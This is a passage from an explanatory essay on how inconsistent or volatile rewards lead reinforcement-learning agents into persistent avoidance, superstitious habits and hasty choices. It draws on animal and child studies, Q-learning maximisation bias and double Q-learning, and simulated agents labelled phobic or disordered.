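One explanation is that it is harder to detect that rewards have stopped when they were inconsistent to begin with. If a charging dock has always worked, a single failure is a strong sign that something has broken. If it has worked half the time, four failures in a row would still happen by chance about 6% of the time, and only a fifth brings the probability below 5%. For a dock that works one time in ten, reaching that threshold takes 29 failures. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* similarly suggests that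 occasional reward makes extinction harder to tell apart from training.

The evidence suggests that animals count failures rather than track reward over time. Animals rewarded on fewer trials usually also receive fewer rewards per minute, so either could make them slower to detect a change. Four experiments in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect* separated the two by making the always-rewarded signal longer, so that both signals brought the same amount of reward per minute. The proportion of rewarded trials still predicted how many trials extinction took. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, also concluded that the rate of reward was not responsible for the effect. The thesis *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* reports that, in rats, extra extinction trials eliminated the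 effect but longer trials did not.

People may base their choices on the pattern of recent outcomes. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev fitted choices best with a model in which each choice depends on earlier occasions with the same last four outcomes. A learner rewarded half the time in training has met runs of four failures before, often followed by a reward, but a learner rewarded every time has never met one.

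The effect does not always appear in mice. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* did not find it in two experiments that controlled for the rate of reward, and *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* did not find it for fear responses.

An ordinary Q-learning agent does not show the effect either, and stops responding sooner after inconsistent reward than after constant reward. Suppose it stops once its estimate falls below 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and rewards of 1. After constant reward, its estimate starts at 1 and takes 22 unrewarded trials to fall below 0.1. After reward on half the trials, its estimate starts at about 0.5 and takes only 16. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* notes that learning rules of this type have never explained the standard findings on extinction.

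An agent shows this effect only if it has some record of how irregular its rewards have been. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites work by Redish and colleagues, whose reinforcement-learning agent used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart and showed the effect. Piray and Daw's model, which estimates noise, shows it too. An agent that handles noise better may therefore be slower to abandon a dock that has stopped working. The delay is usually temporary, because the agent keeps recording failures. But if the dock had worked only one time in a hundred, it would take about 300 failures to make chance an unlikely explanation, and each wasted trip uses up the robot's time and charge.

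### Accidental habits

In the cases above, the habit brought reward at some point. In 1948 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described habits that had never had any effect on reward. He gave eight hungry pigeons food at fixed intervals, whatever they did. Six developed distinct routines, such as turning in circles or thrusting the head into a corner of the cage. Skinner compared this to superstition. He suggested that if a bird happened to be turning when food arrived, it turned more often, and so was likely to be turning when food arrived again.

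When John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971, their pigeons mostly ended up pecking as the next food delivery approached, whatever they had been doing when food first came. The routines may therefore come more from how pigeons normally behave around food than from accident.

A greedy agent, however, can behave much as Skinner described. Suppose it chooses one of five actions every second, and a reward of 1 arrives every 15 seconds whatever it does. It counts only immediate reward, its estimate for each action starts at 0, and its learning rate is 0.1. The action it is taking when the first reward arrives gets an estimate of 0.1, while the others stay at 0. This estimate shrinks by a tenth each second until the next reward but never reaches 0, so the agent repeats the same action indefinitely.

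The habit doesn't reduce the agent's reward while every action yields the same amount, so it is not neurotic-like. If each repetition then starts to incur a penalty of 0.01, the estimate still never falls below about 0.019. The agent keeps repeating the action despite the penalty, even though the action does nothing to produce rewards, because every reward it has received arrived while it was doing that action. If it explored, another action would eventually coincide with a reward and the habit could change.

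### Getting an agent to try again

Exploration may not be enough by itself to remedy these habits. In the hot stove example, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 tries the abandoned option on 5% of its choices. Any win on that option raises its estimate above 0.5 and brings the learner back, after about 40 choices on average. But with a learning rate of 0.5, the learner gives up on the option again after about three tries. To keep a good option once it returns, the learner must also average over enough rewards.

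Exploration can also lower the average reward. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several learners on tasks with five options and 300 rounds. In 25% of runs, the greedy learner never chose the best option again after round 50. The ε-greedy learner never failed in this way, but its average reward over all runs was 0.90 per round, compared with 1.01 for the greedy learner. A designer might reasonably accept the greedy learner's failures if the average matters most, but not if every robot has to work.

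A more selective method adds a bonus for options that the agent has rarely tried. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + C √(log t / N)

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and C is a constant. While the agent ignores an option, N stays the same and log t keeps growing, so the option's turn eventually comes. The constant has to suit the size of the rewards. In the hot stove example, after one loss of 2, a learner with C = 2.5 returns to the risky option after six rounds on the sure one. With C = 0.5 it would take about nine million rounds.

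Chen and colleagues trained language models to imitate this rule, and one model learned a version with log(N + 1) in place of log t. The bonus for an ignored option then stops growing, so the model could abandon an option permanently after a few bad results. In six of 64 runs (9.4%), it never returned to the best option after round 150, compared with three (4.7%) for UCB. The difference is only three runs, but the changed formula could account for it.

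Optimistic starting values are another remedy. If the agent's estimates start higher than any realistic reward, each reward lowers the estimate for the option chosen, so the agent tries every option several times before settling. If the hot stove learner averages its rewards, knows that the sure option yields 0, and counts its starting value as four imaginary rewards of +3, its chance of ever abandoning the better option falls from 75% to about 11%. With a constant learning rate, the effect of the starting values soon fades, so the protection doesn't last. Optimistic starting values also can't help the agent discover an option that becomes good after its estimates have fallen to realistic levels.

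To handle that case, the agent has to retest options it avoids, which can do harm. Until the caretaker covered the stairwell in the right corridor, the robot fell in on one trip in four and lost 20 units each time. If the stairwell were still open, an ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 would fall in about once every 80 visits to the fork. A planned test is more efficient. The robot could go right up to 11 times and stop at the first fall, since it would make 11 safe trips only 4% of the time with an open stairwell. But if the stairwell were open, the robot would lose about 23 units on average during the test and would almost always fall.

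Retesting is safer when the robot can learn about an option without choosing it. It could look down the corridor with a camera, or use the records of another robot that still goes that way. Fujikawa notes that experiments can control the hot stove effect by showing people the payoff of the option they did not choose. Denrell and March suggest that slower or less precise learning also makes an agent more likely to try risky and new options, but slower to leave bad ones.

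Avoidance is sensible when the expected loss from a test exceeds the expected gain. If there is a 10% chance that the caretaker has covered the stairwell, the test has an expected loss of about 21 units. A covered stairwell would gain the robot 0.9 units per trip, so at a 10% chance the expected gain is 0.09 per trip, and the test is worthwhile only if the robot has about 230 trips ahead of it. A robot with 50 trips left should keep going left, even if the stairwell happens to be covered. Howard calls some simulated agents phobic for avoiding safe squares on a grid, but whether such an agent is making a mistake depends on what it could have found out and how much it would have lost by doing so. If a fall would destroy the robot, it should not test the corridor by driving into it, however many trips it has left.

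## Impulsive behaviour

A robot can get less reward than it could have by acting hastily, as well as by avoiding a harmless corridor. It may take a small reward now instead of a larger one later, or commit to a choice on too little evidence. Inconsistent feedback can cause both behaviours, through different mechanisms, and taking the early reward is often the right response to such feedback.

### Unreliable delivery as extra discounting

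Suppose a robot can take 4 units of charge at once or wait 10 steps for 10 units. With γ = 0.99 and reliable delivery, waiting is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.0. Now suppose that at each step there is a 10% chance that the charging station withdraws its offer and the trip ends with nothing. Waiting is then worth

10 × (0.99 × 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 3.2

so the robot should take the 4 units. The two choices are equally good when the risk is about 7.8% per step.

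Q-learning makes this adjustment without estimating the risk. After each step of waiting, it moves its estimate towards 0.99 times the value of the next state 90% of the time and towards zero otherwise. On average, this equals learning with a discount factor of 0.891. No other policy would earn more reward, although an observer who knew only that the designer had set γ to 0.99 might call the robot impulsive.

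This works only if the risk grows with the wait. If the station failed on one trip in ten no matter how long the robot waited, waiting would still be worth about 8.1. The robot must also risk losing the small reward by waiting. If it could still collect the 4 units after a withdrawal, waiting would be worth about 5.6, more than the 4 units it could take immediately.

Sozou (1998) notes in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* that a known, constant risk implies exponential discounting, which a fixed γ also produces. People's short-term choices instead fit a risk that falls as the delay grows. Uncertainty about the risk can produce this pattern. Suppose the withdrawal rate is equally likely to be 2% or 30% per step, and ignore γ. A reward of 5 units in two steps is worth about 3.6, so the robot takes 4 units now. If both rewards are ten steps further away, the 4 units are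 worth about 1.7 and the 5 units about 2.0, so the robot prefers the 5 units.

A robot that planned to wait for the 5 units might grab the 4 when they came within reach. Waiting is still better, because an offer that has survived ten steps probably has the lower withdrawal rate, which makes the 5 units worth about 4.7. Only a robot that ignores this evidence switches to the 4, and it loses about 0.7 units.

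### Children and an unreliable adult

In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested whether an adult's unreliability makes children less willing to wait. They randomly assigned 28 children, averaging four and a half years old, to two groups of 14. Each child first did an art project with a researcher, who told them they could use some worn crayons now or wait for better supplies. She later made a similar offer with stickers. She had sealed the crayons and the sticker to make them hard to open, and every child waited the full two and a half minutes both times. In the reliable group, she returned with what she had promised. In the unreliable group, she apologised, said there were no better supplies after all, and helped the child use the old ones.

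The researcher then put a marshmallow in front of the child and promised a second if the child had not eaten the first when she returned. Children waited an average of 3 minutes 2 seconds in the unreliable group and 12 minutes 2 seconds in the reliable group. Only one of the 14 children in the unreliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with nine in the reliable group. The true gap may be larger, because the experiment stopped at 15 minutes. The University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature* reports that Aslin had expected a difference of about a minute.

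The researchers found no systematic difference in mood between the groups as the wait began, so disappointment is a less likely explanation. They argue that one cannot infer poor self-control from a short wait without knowing what the child expected, but they do not claim that self-control is irrelevant.

The discounting calculation doesn't carry over directly, because the unreliable researcher never took anything away. A child who waited in vain would presumably still have the first marshmallow. Eating it early makes sense if waiting is unpleasant and the second marshmallow is unlikely to come. For example, if the wait reduces the value of any marshmallow by 20%, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 + p) marshmallows eaten immediately, where p is the chance of a second one, so waiting is better only if p exceeds 25%. Kidd and colleagues add that a child might fear losing the first marshmallow.

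*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (Pesch and Koenig, 2018) used a similar design with 75 children aged three and four. Children with a reliable adult waited 12 minutes 14 seconds on average, and those with an adult who broke her promises waited 8 minutes 55 seconds. This gap of just over three minutes is much smaller than the nine-minute gap in the first study, which may have exaggerated the effect because its groups were small.

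In a third group, the adult announced that she was keeping the best supplies for herself, but she did return with another set. These children waited only 6 minutes 34 seconds, even though they had received something for waiting. The difference between the two groups whose adult behaved badly may be due to chance, but bringing supplies was clearly not enough to restore the children's patience. The adult's behaviour also made children less willing to share with her, but it did not affect whether they asked her for information or believed her answers. Pesch and Koenig take this to mean that the children were responding to a breach of trust between people, rather than simply lowering their general estimate of her reliability.

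In another experiment, *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure. Children's expectations about other people seem to affect how long they wait, but these experiments are weak evidence about reinforcement-learning agents. The children in Kidd and colleagues' study changed their behaviour after two disappointments over crayons and stickers. With a learning rate of 0.1, two rewards of zero would lower a Q-learning estimate by only 19%, and an agent with a separate table entry for each situation would not change its estimate for marshmallows at all.

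### Haste that outlasts its cause

Taking the 4 units becomes neurotic-like if the robot keeps doing it after delivery becomes reliable. It then gives up about 5 units on every trip because it still acts on values it learned when delivery was unreliable. As in the hot stove effect, it does not wait long enough to discover the change.

Exploration helps less here than it does at the fork. Suppose the robot can take the 4 units at any step, which ends the trip, and uses ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1. Its old estimates favour taking the 4 units with ten, nine or eight steps left, and waiting after that. It must therefore wait at random three times in a row before it reaches the steps where it would wait by choice. Each random wait has a probability of 5%, so this happens on about one trip in 8,000. Repeating each random action for several steps, as Dabney and colleagues propose, would make such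 a run much more likely.

The extra discounting and the persistence of the habit are both derived from the learning rule. Testing them would require training agents with withdrawals, then making delivery reliable and measuring how long the agents kept taking the small reward. Kidd and colleagues' experiment cannot replace this test because each child did the marshmallow task only once, immediately after the art project.

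### Why the highest estimate is too high

When an agent commits to an option too early, it is often because that option gave high rewards by chance. Suppose two docks each give a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true value of both is 0. After one visit to each, the higher reward is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, an average of +0.5. With ten docks, the highest reward is +1 unless all ten give −1, which happens once in 1,024 times. Each reward is an unbiased estimate of its dock's value, but the highest is usually too high, an error called maximisation bias.

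Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions because its update target includes the highest estimate in the next state. An overestimate there raises the estimate for the action that led to that state, and then the estimates for earlier actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors of any kind can cause this bias, including errors from a neural network or a changing environment, and that Q-learning's overestimates grow with the number of actions.

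A two-state example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning shows how the bias affects choices. The agent starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also brings 0 but leads to state B, where the agent can choose among many actions. Each of these ends the episode with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so going left is worse on average than going right.

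Suppose B has ten actions, all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and γ is 1. On its first visit to B, the agent tries an action and happens to get +1.2, so the estimate for that action rises to 0.12. The next time the agent goes left, the highest estimate in B is 0.12, so the estimate for going left rises to 0.012, and left now looks better than right. If the first reward had been −1.2, the estimate for that action would have fallen to −0.12, but the nine untried actions would still have had estimates of 0, so the highest estimate in B and the estimate for going left would not have changed. The estimate for going left can therefore rise after one lucky reward, but it cannot fall below 0 until the estimates for all ten actions in B are negative.

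In Sutton and Barto's simulation, averaged over 10,000 runs with ε = 0.1, Q-learning at first went left much more often than right. This preference faded as the agent gained experience in state B, but after 300 episodes the agent still went left more than 5% of the time, the rate that random picks alone would produce. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) found a similar early preference for going left in a variant where that move led to one of several states at random.

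### Double Q-learning and the bias it leaves

The bias arises because the agent uses the same lucky rewards to pick an action and to judge its value. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, separates these steps by keeping two tables of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and updating one of them at random after each action. When it updates Q_A, the rule is

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

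where a\* is the action with the highest estimate for the next state in Q_A. Table A picks the action and table B supplies its value. The next update may do the reverse. With the two docks, table A may pick a dock because it paid +1 on a lucky visit, but table B has learned from different visits, so its reading for that dock is still 0 on average. In Sutton and Barto's example, double Q-learning was almost unaffected by the bias.

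Van Hasselt's roulette test shows how large the overestimates can become. The agent could place any of 170 bets of $1, each with an average loss of about 5 cents, or walk away with nothing. Each trial updated the estimates for all the actions. After 100,000 trials with γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so a greedy agent with these estimates would never walk away.

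The agent was already learning about every bet on every trial, so more exploration would not have helped. The estimates are nearly equal, so most of the remaining error is common to all of them. At this learning rate, this shared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.05, because each bet leads back to the same overvalued table. A hundredfold increase in trials therefore removes only about a fifth of it. A learning rate that fell more slowly brought the estimates down to about $9.60, and double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

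Van Hasselt also compared Q-learning and double Q-learning on a small grid where each ordinary step gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal chance, an average of −1, and the goal gave +5. Over 10,000 runs, double Q-learning received much more reward per step. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting position's value was not much closer to the true value than Q-learning's, so a better policy does not always mean more accurate estimates.

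Double Q-learning can also make estimates too low. Suppose two docks are truly worth 11 and 10, and table A picks the worse one 20% of the time. Table B's value for the chosen dock then averages 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.8, which is below the better dock's 11. Van Hasselt proves that, on average, this estimate never exceeds the true maximum. It equals the maximum only if table A always picks one of the best actions, as it must when all actions are equally good. This is why the method does so well in state B and at roulette, where the noisy actions are all worth the same or nearly so.

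*ADDQ* (2025) notes that double Q-learning can underestimate values even in a simple chain like Sutton and Barto's. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the agent can only approximate its updates, underestimation may create several stable sets of wrong estimates, so learning can settle on a poor policy. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) also finds that replacing overestimates with underestimates is not always an improvement. Its method takes the lowest of several estimates for each action and then chooses the highest of these, so the designer can adjust the bias by changing the number of estimates.

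Neural-network agents often use a variant called Double DQN, in which the current network picks the action and an older copy estimates its value. The copy has learned from much of the same experience, so its errors are not independent of the current network's. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction for overestimation as partial.

Controlled simulations have tested whether noisy rewards lead agents to prefer worse options. They measured choices and rewards, but not whether one more observation would have been worthwhile. Calling the result impulsive is an interpretation, and it fits the early episodes best, because by the end of the roulette test the agent had plenty of evidence but was weighing it badly.

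### When noise attracts and when it repels

Maximisation bias draws an agent towards noisy rewards because the agent takes the highest of several estimates. Yet Vivanti and colleagues' 100 agents all abandoned a noisy arm for a steady one that gave lower rewards. This is the hot stove effect, which comes from choosing actions by their estimates. The two results are compatible because they arise in different parts of the learning process.

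Attraction depends most on the number of noisy actions. Vivanti and colleagues' game had only one noisy arm, and the highest of a single estimate has no upward bias. Suppose the agent in state B averages the rewards from each action and tries all the actions equally often. With two actions, the expected highest average stays above 0 until the agent has tried each about 32 times. With ten actions, it stays above 0 until about 237 tries of each, and with a hundred, until about 629.

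Attraction is therefore strongest early in training. It also tends to correct itself, because an agent drawn to an overrated option collects the rewards that lower the option's estimated value. Van Hasselt notes that ε-greedy action selection helps Q-learning in this way. The correction can be very slow when noisy actions lead back to the same state, as in roulette. Repulsion becomes more likely as training goes on, because each visit to a noisy option is another chance for a run of bad rewards.

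A greedy agent could first be attracted to state B and later repelled by it. Suppose the actions in B were worth +0.1 on average, so that going left was correct. Lucky rewards would draw the agent to B. With a constant learning rate, a long enough run of bad rewards would eventually make it go right for good. This would take longer with more actions in B, because the agent's estimates for all of them would have to fall below the value of going right. Continued exploration weakens the repulsion but does not remove the upward bias from the updates, so attraction is the more likely problem with many noisy actions and regular exploration.

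Noise can also attract an agent even when the rewards are unbiased. *A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds* (Larchenko, Osinenko and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on a 10 × 10 grid with two routes to the goal. One was predictable and took 18 steps. The other crossed a "heated" region that added random moves to the agent's own and made the trip longer on average. The agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 100 for reaching the goal, so the noise affected where it went but not the reward for a step or for reaching the goal.

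Nearly all the agents that reached the goal took the heated route when the learning rate was about 0.09, but most took the predictable route after 300,000 steps when the rate was above 0.4. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that the random moves act as extra exploration, so poorly trained agents reach the goal sooner through the heated region and then keep using that route, which is close to committing on too little evidence. At the highest noise level and a learning rate of 0.1, agents with ε = 0.1 took about 5 million steps to change routes, whereas agents that moved entirely at random during training learned a similar policy in 50,000 steps.

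Double Q-learning gave no advantage on this grid, which suggests that maximisation bias was not the main cause. A designer whose robots crowd into a noisy area could run the same comparison. If double Q-learning ends the attraction, overestimated values are the likely cause. If it does not, the designer should look at how the robots explore.

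## Simulated navigation agents described as neurotic or disordered

Larchenko and colleagues used no psychiatric terms for agents that kept taking a noisy route, but other researchers have called simulated agents phobic, compulsive or anxious for similar behaviour. One such agent is a route planner that avoids squares it associates with bad food. In another case, agents learn from seven altered reward schemes, each named after a psychiatric disorder.

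### Howard's catalogue of faults

Howard gives both a broad definition of neurosis and a narrower one, in which a machine is distinctly neurotic if it records past experience too intensely and then applies the lesson too widely. For example, an agent that has learned to connect red with fire might treat a red car as dangerous.

He lists 14 faults that could affect a robot planning its route on a grid. Many involve switching, such as alternating the first step between two equally good routes, repeatedly rewriting the opening of the plan, or going back and forth between the entrances of two long corridors. Some involve stalling, such as planning without moving, or staying in the mapped part of a building when the goal lies outside it. The robot might also repeatedly approach the same strip of ground and retreat from it, or keep to a route that turns out far worse than the plan predicted.

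Most of these faults have little to do with reward. Howard traces them to near-ties between plans, frequent replanning without commitment to the current plan, and either limited visibility or drifting priorities. When two routes score almost the same, a rounding error can decide which one the robot picks. A robot that replans at every step may then reverse direction at every step.

The loss comes from the reversals, since taking the worse of two nearly equal routes adds very few moves. Suppose one corridor takes 50 moves and the other 51. Always taking the longer one wastes one move per trip, while stepping into one corridor and backing out to take the other wastes two. A fixed rule for breaking ties would stop the reversals, even if it always picked the longer corridor.

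One of the faults can arise without noise, ties or learning. Howard describes an agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest "fear" value. Square A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the agent moves to the 0.3 square, B. B's other neighbours both have values of 0.4, so the agent moves back to A and repeats these two moves forever. Shannon's maze machine could get stuck in a similar loop, but only after it had learned a route. This agent gets stuck because it looks only one step ahead.

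The suggested remedies are mostly simple. The robot carries out the first few steps of a plan before reconsidering, switches plans only for a worthwhile improvement, and averages out small fluctuations in its cost estimates. It drops its commitment if it detects danger, a large gain or something new. Howard names the measurements that should improve under each remedy but reports no values for them. He uses diagrams to show how each fault could arise, but demonstrates only avoidance, which he calls phobia, in a running simulation.

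### Two detours around bad memories

The simulation uses a 10 by 10 grid that contains food, as well as rocks and other impassable squares. The agent can see all the food but not whether it is poisonous. When the agent gets hungry enough, it plans a route to a food square, where it may find a good meal, poison, or little or nothing to eat. A bad meal leaves a trail of bad memory on the grid, which counts against those squares when the agent plans later routes.

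The planner uses A\*, a standard search method that finds the route with the lowest total score by extending the most promising partial routes first. It judges a partial route by its score so far plus an estimate of the score for the rest. Each move adds 1 to the score, and crossing a remembered square adds extra.

Howard publishes two moments from the simulation, each with a line from the program's log that compares the chosen route with a shorter one:

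| | First case, chosen | First case, shorter | Second case, chosen | Second case, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 12 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum of bad memory along the route | 5.037 | 5.824 | 1.578 | 2.308 |
| Cost charged for memory | 8.153 | 0 | 2.761 | 0 |
| Total logged cost | 20.153 | 10.000 | 7.761 | 4.000 |

In the first case, both routes lead to the same food. In the second, they lead to different food squares, and the agent chose the more distant square.

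The log overstates how wasteful the detours were. It lists their totals as about twice those of the shorter routes, but it adds a penalty for bad memories only to the chosen route, although the shorter route crosses more bad memory. In the first case, the planner added about 1.62 per unit of memory. At that rate, the shorter route would total about 19.4, slightly less than the chosen route's 20.2. In the second case, the rate was about 1.75, and the shorter route would total about 8.0, slightly more than the chosen route's 7.8.

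Howard gives no formula for converting memory into a route penalty, and the penalty per unit evidently varies, so these estimates are rough. In the first case, the detour would score better only if the penalty were above about 2.5 per unit. In both cases the planner rated the two routes almost equally, so a learned aversion was not overwhelming every other consideration. The detours also did not avoid much bad memory, since the longer route still crossed 86% as much as the shorter one in the first case and 68% as much in the second.

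Whether the detours were a mistake depends on whether the remembered squares could still harm the agent. Poison acts when the agent eats, and the program then removes the food and places new food elsewhere at random. If crossing a remembered square is harmless, the agent wasted two of 12 moves in the first case. In the second case, it may have wasted one of five, but the nearer food might have been poisonous, which would have made going further sensible.

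The first case therefore seems to meet two conditions of the working definition of neurotic-like behaviour, because the behaviour left the agent worse off and came from what the agent had remembered. A single log line cannot show that the behaviour persisted. Howard describes the avoidance as stable but does not report how often the agent took such detours or how long it kept taking them.

Unlike the learners in earlier sections, this agent has no value estimates that it corrects after each surprise. It plans a new route whenever it gets hungry, and it learns only by adding to its map of bad memories. The food does give it inconsistent feedback, because good and bad meals look the same in advance. Testing whether this inconsistency matters would require running the same agent on a grid where the bad squares were always bad and comparing the detours. Howard presents only one type of simulation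 and does not make this comparison.

He accepts that the simple remedies would not cure a phobia, since an agent can commit firmly to a needless detour. He proposes using genetic programming to evolve test worlds that provoke the worst behaviour, then retraining the agent on them. This might well reveal failures that a designer would not think of, but the paper reports no results from it.

### Seven altered reward schemes

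In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) trained agents on rewards and compared them with controls. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which directly adjusts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and limits the size of each adjustment. They saw a 7 by 7 area of the grid and could turn left, turn right or move forward. They also computed six numbers, called appraisals, that summarised their situation. One of these, coping potential, is the share of known threats that are out of view, so it falls when a threat comes into view.

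Four of the grids contained hazards. One had moving obstacles and two had lava. In the fourth, the agent had to choose between a valuable goal behind a corridor lined with lava and a goal worth 15% as much at the same distance in the open. Of the other three grids, one offered a choice between a near and a far reward, one had a "drug" tile that the agent could use repeatedly, and one had a "trauma" tile on the short route to the goal.

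For each disorder, Prasad made one change and strengthened it in four steps. The last column compares ordinary PPO with the strongest version of each change.

| Label | What changed | Main measure | Ordinary → strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty when threats are in view | Choice of the valuable goal beside the lava | 0.73 → 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalty when threats are out of view | Death rate | 0.00 → 0.70 |
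| Compulsive checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint, halved at each return | Checking rate | 0.00 → 0.29 |
| Depression | Cost for each step forward | Share of actions that move forward | 0.81 → 0.00 |
| Impulsivity | Lower discount factor | Choice of the near reward | 0.46 → 0.94 |
| Addiction | Bonus on the drug tile that never wears off | Share of time on the tile | 0.00 → 0.76 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Penalty on the trauma tile | Distance from the tile | 2.20 → 5.76 |

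Each result is an average over 10 training runs (30 for anxiety), with 40 test episodes per run. Prasad fixed the main measures in advance because earlier work, including Prasad's own, had relied on single runs and labelled behaviour only after seeing it. The same criticism applies to Howard's two cases.

The controls were ordinary PPO, PPO with random numbers in place of the appraisals, PPO with appraisals but no change to the reward, and PPO with a bonus for novelty. According to Prasad, none of them reproduced any of the disorders, though agents with appraisals alone chose the valuable goal less often than ordinary agents (53% of the time against 73%). Agents with the weakest anxiety penalty chose it 43% of the time, with a margin of error of 18 points, so that penalty's effect could be due to chance, but the stronger penalties had a clear effect.

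Some of the paper's claims don't fit its figures. Prasad describes every disorder as rising steadily with the size of the change, but choice of the near reward fell from 61% to 56% and later from 100% to 94%. The stated plan was to analyse only runs that succeeded in at least half of their test episodes. An agent that never moves forward cannot reach a goal, so the results for severe depression must include runs that didn't meet this criterion.

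The ordinary agents in the impulsivity task are a poor baseline for healthy behaviour. The far reward was worth 1 at a distance of about nine steps, and the near one 0.5 at about three. At the ordinary discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the far reward was therefore worth about 0.91 and the near one about 0.49, yet the agents took the near one 46% of the time. The near reward becomes the better choice only when γ falls below about 0.89. Lowering γ to 0.6 made it the correct choice by the agent's own discount factor, so only an observer who judged by the original 0.99 would call that choice impulsive.

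Most of these changes reward or penalize the same behaviour that the main measure counts. Prasad acknowledges this and treats these results only as a check that the changes work as intended. Prasad also makes the more ambitious claim that the disorders vary along two dimensions, approach to reward and avoidance of threat. An analysis without hand-chosen axes separated four of the disorders moderately well, scoring 0.31 on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (perfect separation). Some separation is expected when each group has learned from a different reward scheme.

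### What went wrong with checking

The checking bonus was Prasad's third design. The first penalised the agent for low certainty, which the program measured by how evenly the agent spread its probabilities over the three actions. This reduced checking, because the agent could avoid the penalty by acting decisively and then had no reason to go back and check.

The second design gave agents a constant bonus for every return to the checkpoint. The agents ignored the bonus and went to the goal when it was below a certain size. Above that size, they circled back to the checkpoint indefinitely and never reached the goal. This is the wandering problem again, in which a small repeated reward outweighs a larger one that ends the episode.

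Halving the bonus at each return limited its total to twice the initial amount, and the agents then checked several times before moving on. Prasad tried several sizes of bonus and kept the range in which checking rose while the agents still completed the task, so the smooth increase is partly a product of this tuning. The failures are at least as informative, because they show how easily a designer can misjudge which reward will produce a familiar-looking behaviour.

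### Was any of the feedback inconsistent?

None of the seven changes was meant to make rewards unreliable. A tile that gave a penalty gave it on every visit, and a step forward always carried the same penalty. The checking bonus comes closest to inconsistent feedback, since it shrinks with each return and the inputs that Prasad describes do not include a count of returns. Two visits with the same inputs can therefore give different bonuses. But the constant bonus produced even more extreme repeated checking, so the inconsistency was not the cause.

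One follow-up experiment did use penalties that were unrelated to the threats. Prasad took the strongest anxiety penalty in the conflict task and either shuffled the appraisals behind it among agents training in parallel or replaced them with random numbers. A further version based the penalty on a different appraisal. The penalties stayed similar in size and frequency.

With the original penalty, the agents never chose the goal beside the lava and stayed 6.64 squares from the lava on average. With each of the altered penalties, they chose that goal at least 80% of the time and stayed 3.0 to 3.5 squares away. Ordinary agents stayed 4.37 squares away, so unpredictable punishment did not make these agents avoidant and, if anything, brought them closer to the lava. One possible reason is that a penalty with the same average everywhere discourages extra steps without favouring either route.

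This is useful evidence against the simple idea that erratic punishment makes an agent fearful. It agrees with the mathematics of reward noise, since PPO averages over many steps before each update, which mostly cancels out the random part of the penalty. But Prasad measured avoidance, not switching or turning back, so these agents may have been more erratic in ways the experiment didn't record.

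### Avoidance after the penalty has gone

To see whether the behaviour would last, Prasad took the most severely affected agents, removed the change that had caused the problem, and trained them further. There were five agents for each disorder. Mania, checking and addiction disappeared completely. On average, the anxious agents chose the valuable goal, and the agents trained with the trauma tile took the short route, only 20% of the time. Those averages and their margins of error are consistent with one of the five agents in each group recovering fully and the other four not recovering at all.

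Removing a penalty changes the actual reward for an action, so this experiment tests volatility, in the form of a single change at a known time. The agents that failed to recover almost fully meet the working definition. They gave up most of the available reward because of what they had learned, and the behaviour persisted through further training. In the conflict task, they settled for a goal worth 15% as much as the other. The hot stove effect explains their failure to recover.

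Prasad then tried two treatments. Rewarding the agents for reaching the feared route failed because they never went there to collect the reward. What worked was a penalty on the safe route that started high and faded to zero during training. In tests without the penalty, the agents chose the valuable goal 93% of the time in the conflict task and the short route 90% of the time in the trauma task. These averages match recovery in 14 of 15 agents and nine of ten, respectively. The groups are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

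The treatment can also be dangerous, because it forces the agent onto a route without checking that the hazard has gone. It therefore suits a simulation in which the designer has just removed the penalty. The robot at the fork would need some evidence that the stairwell was no longer a hazard before anyone penalised it for avoiding the right corridor.

In a three-dimensional environment, where agents saw camera-like images and had no appraisals, depression and addiction had broadly the same effects as before. Anxiety had no effect, because ordinary agents already kept entirely to the safe route. Prasad's main text and supplement differ on some points of this experiment. The main text reports five runs per condition and as much forward movement in addicted agents as in ordinary ones, while the supplement reports three runs and forward movement falling from 73% of actions to between 47% and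 65%.

### The same behaviours from other causes

Other studies have produced compulsive, addicted or anxious-looking agents without making their rewards unreliable.

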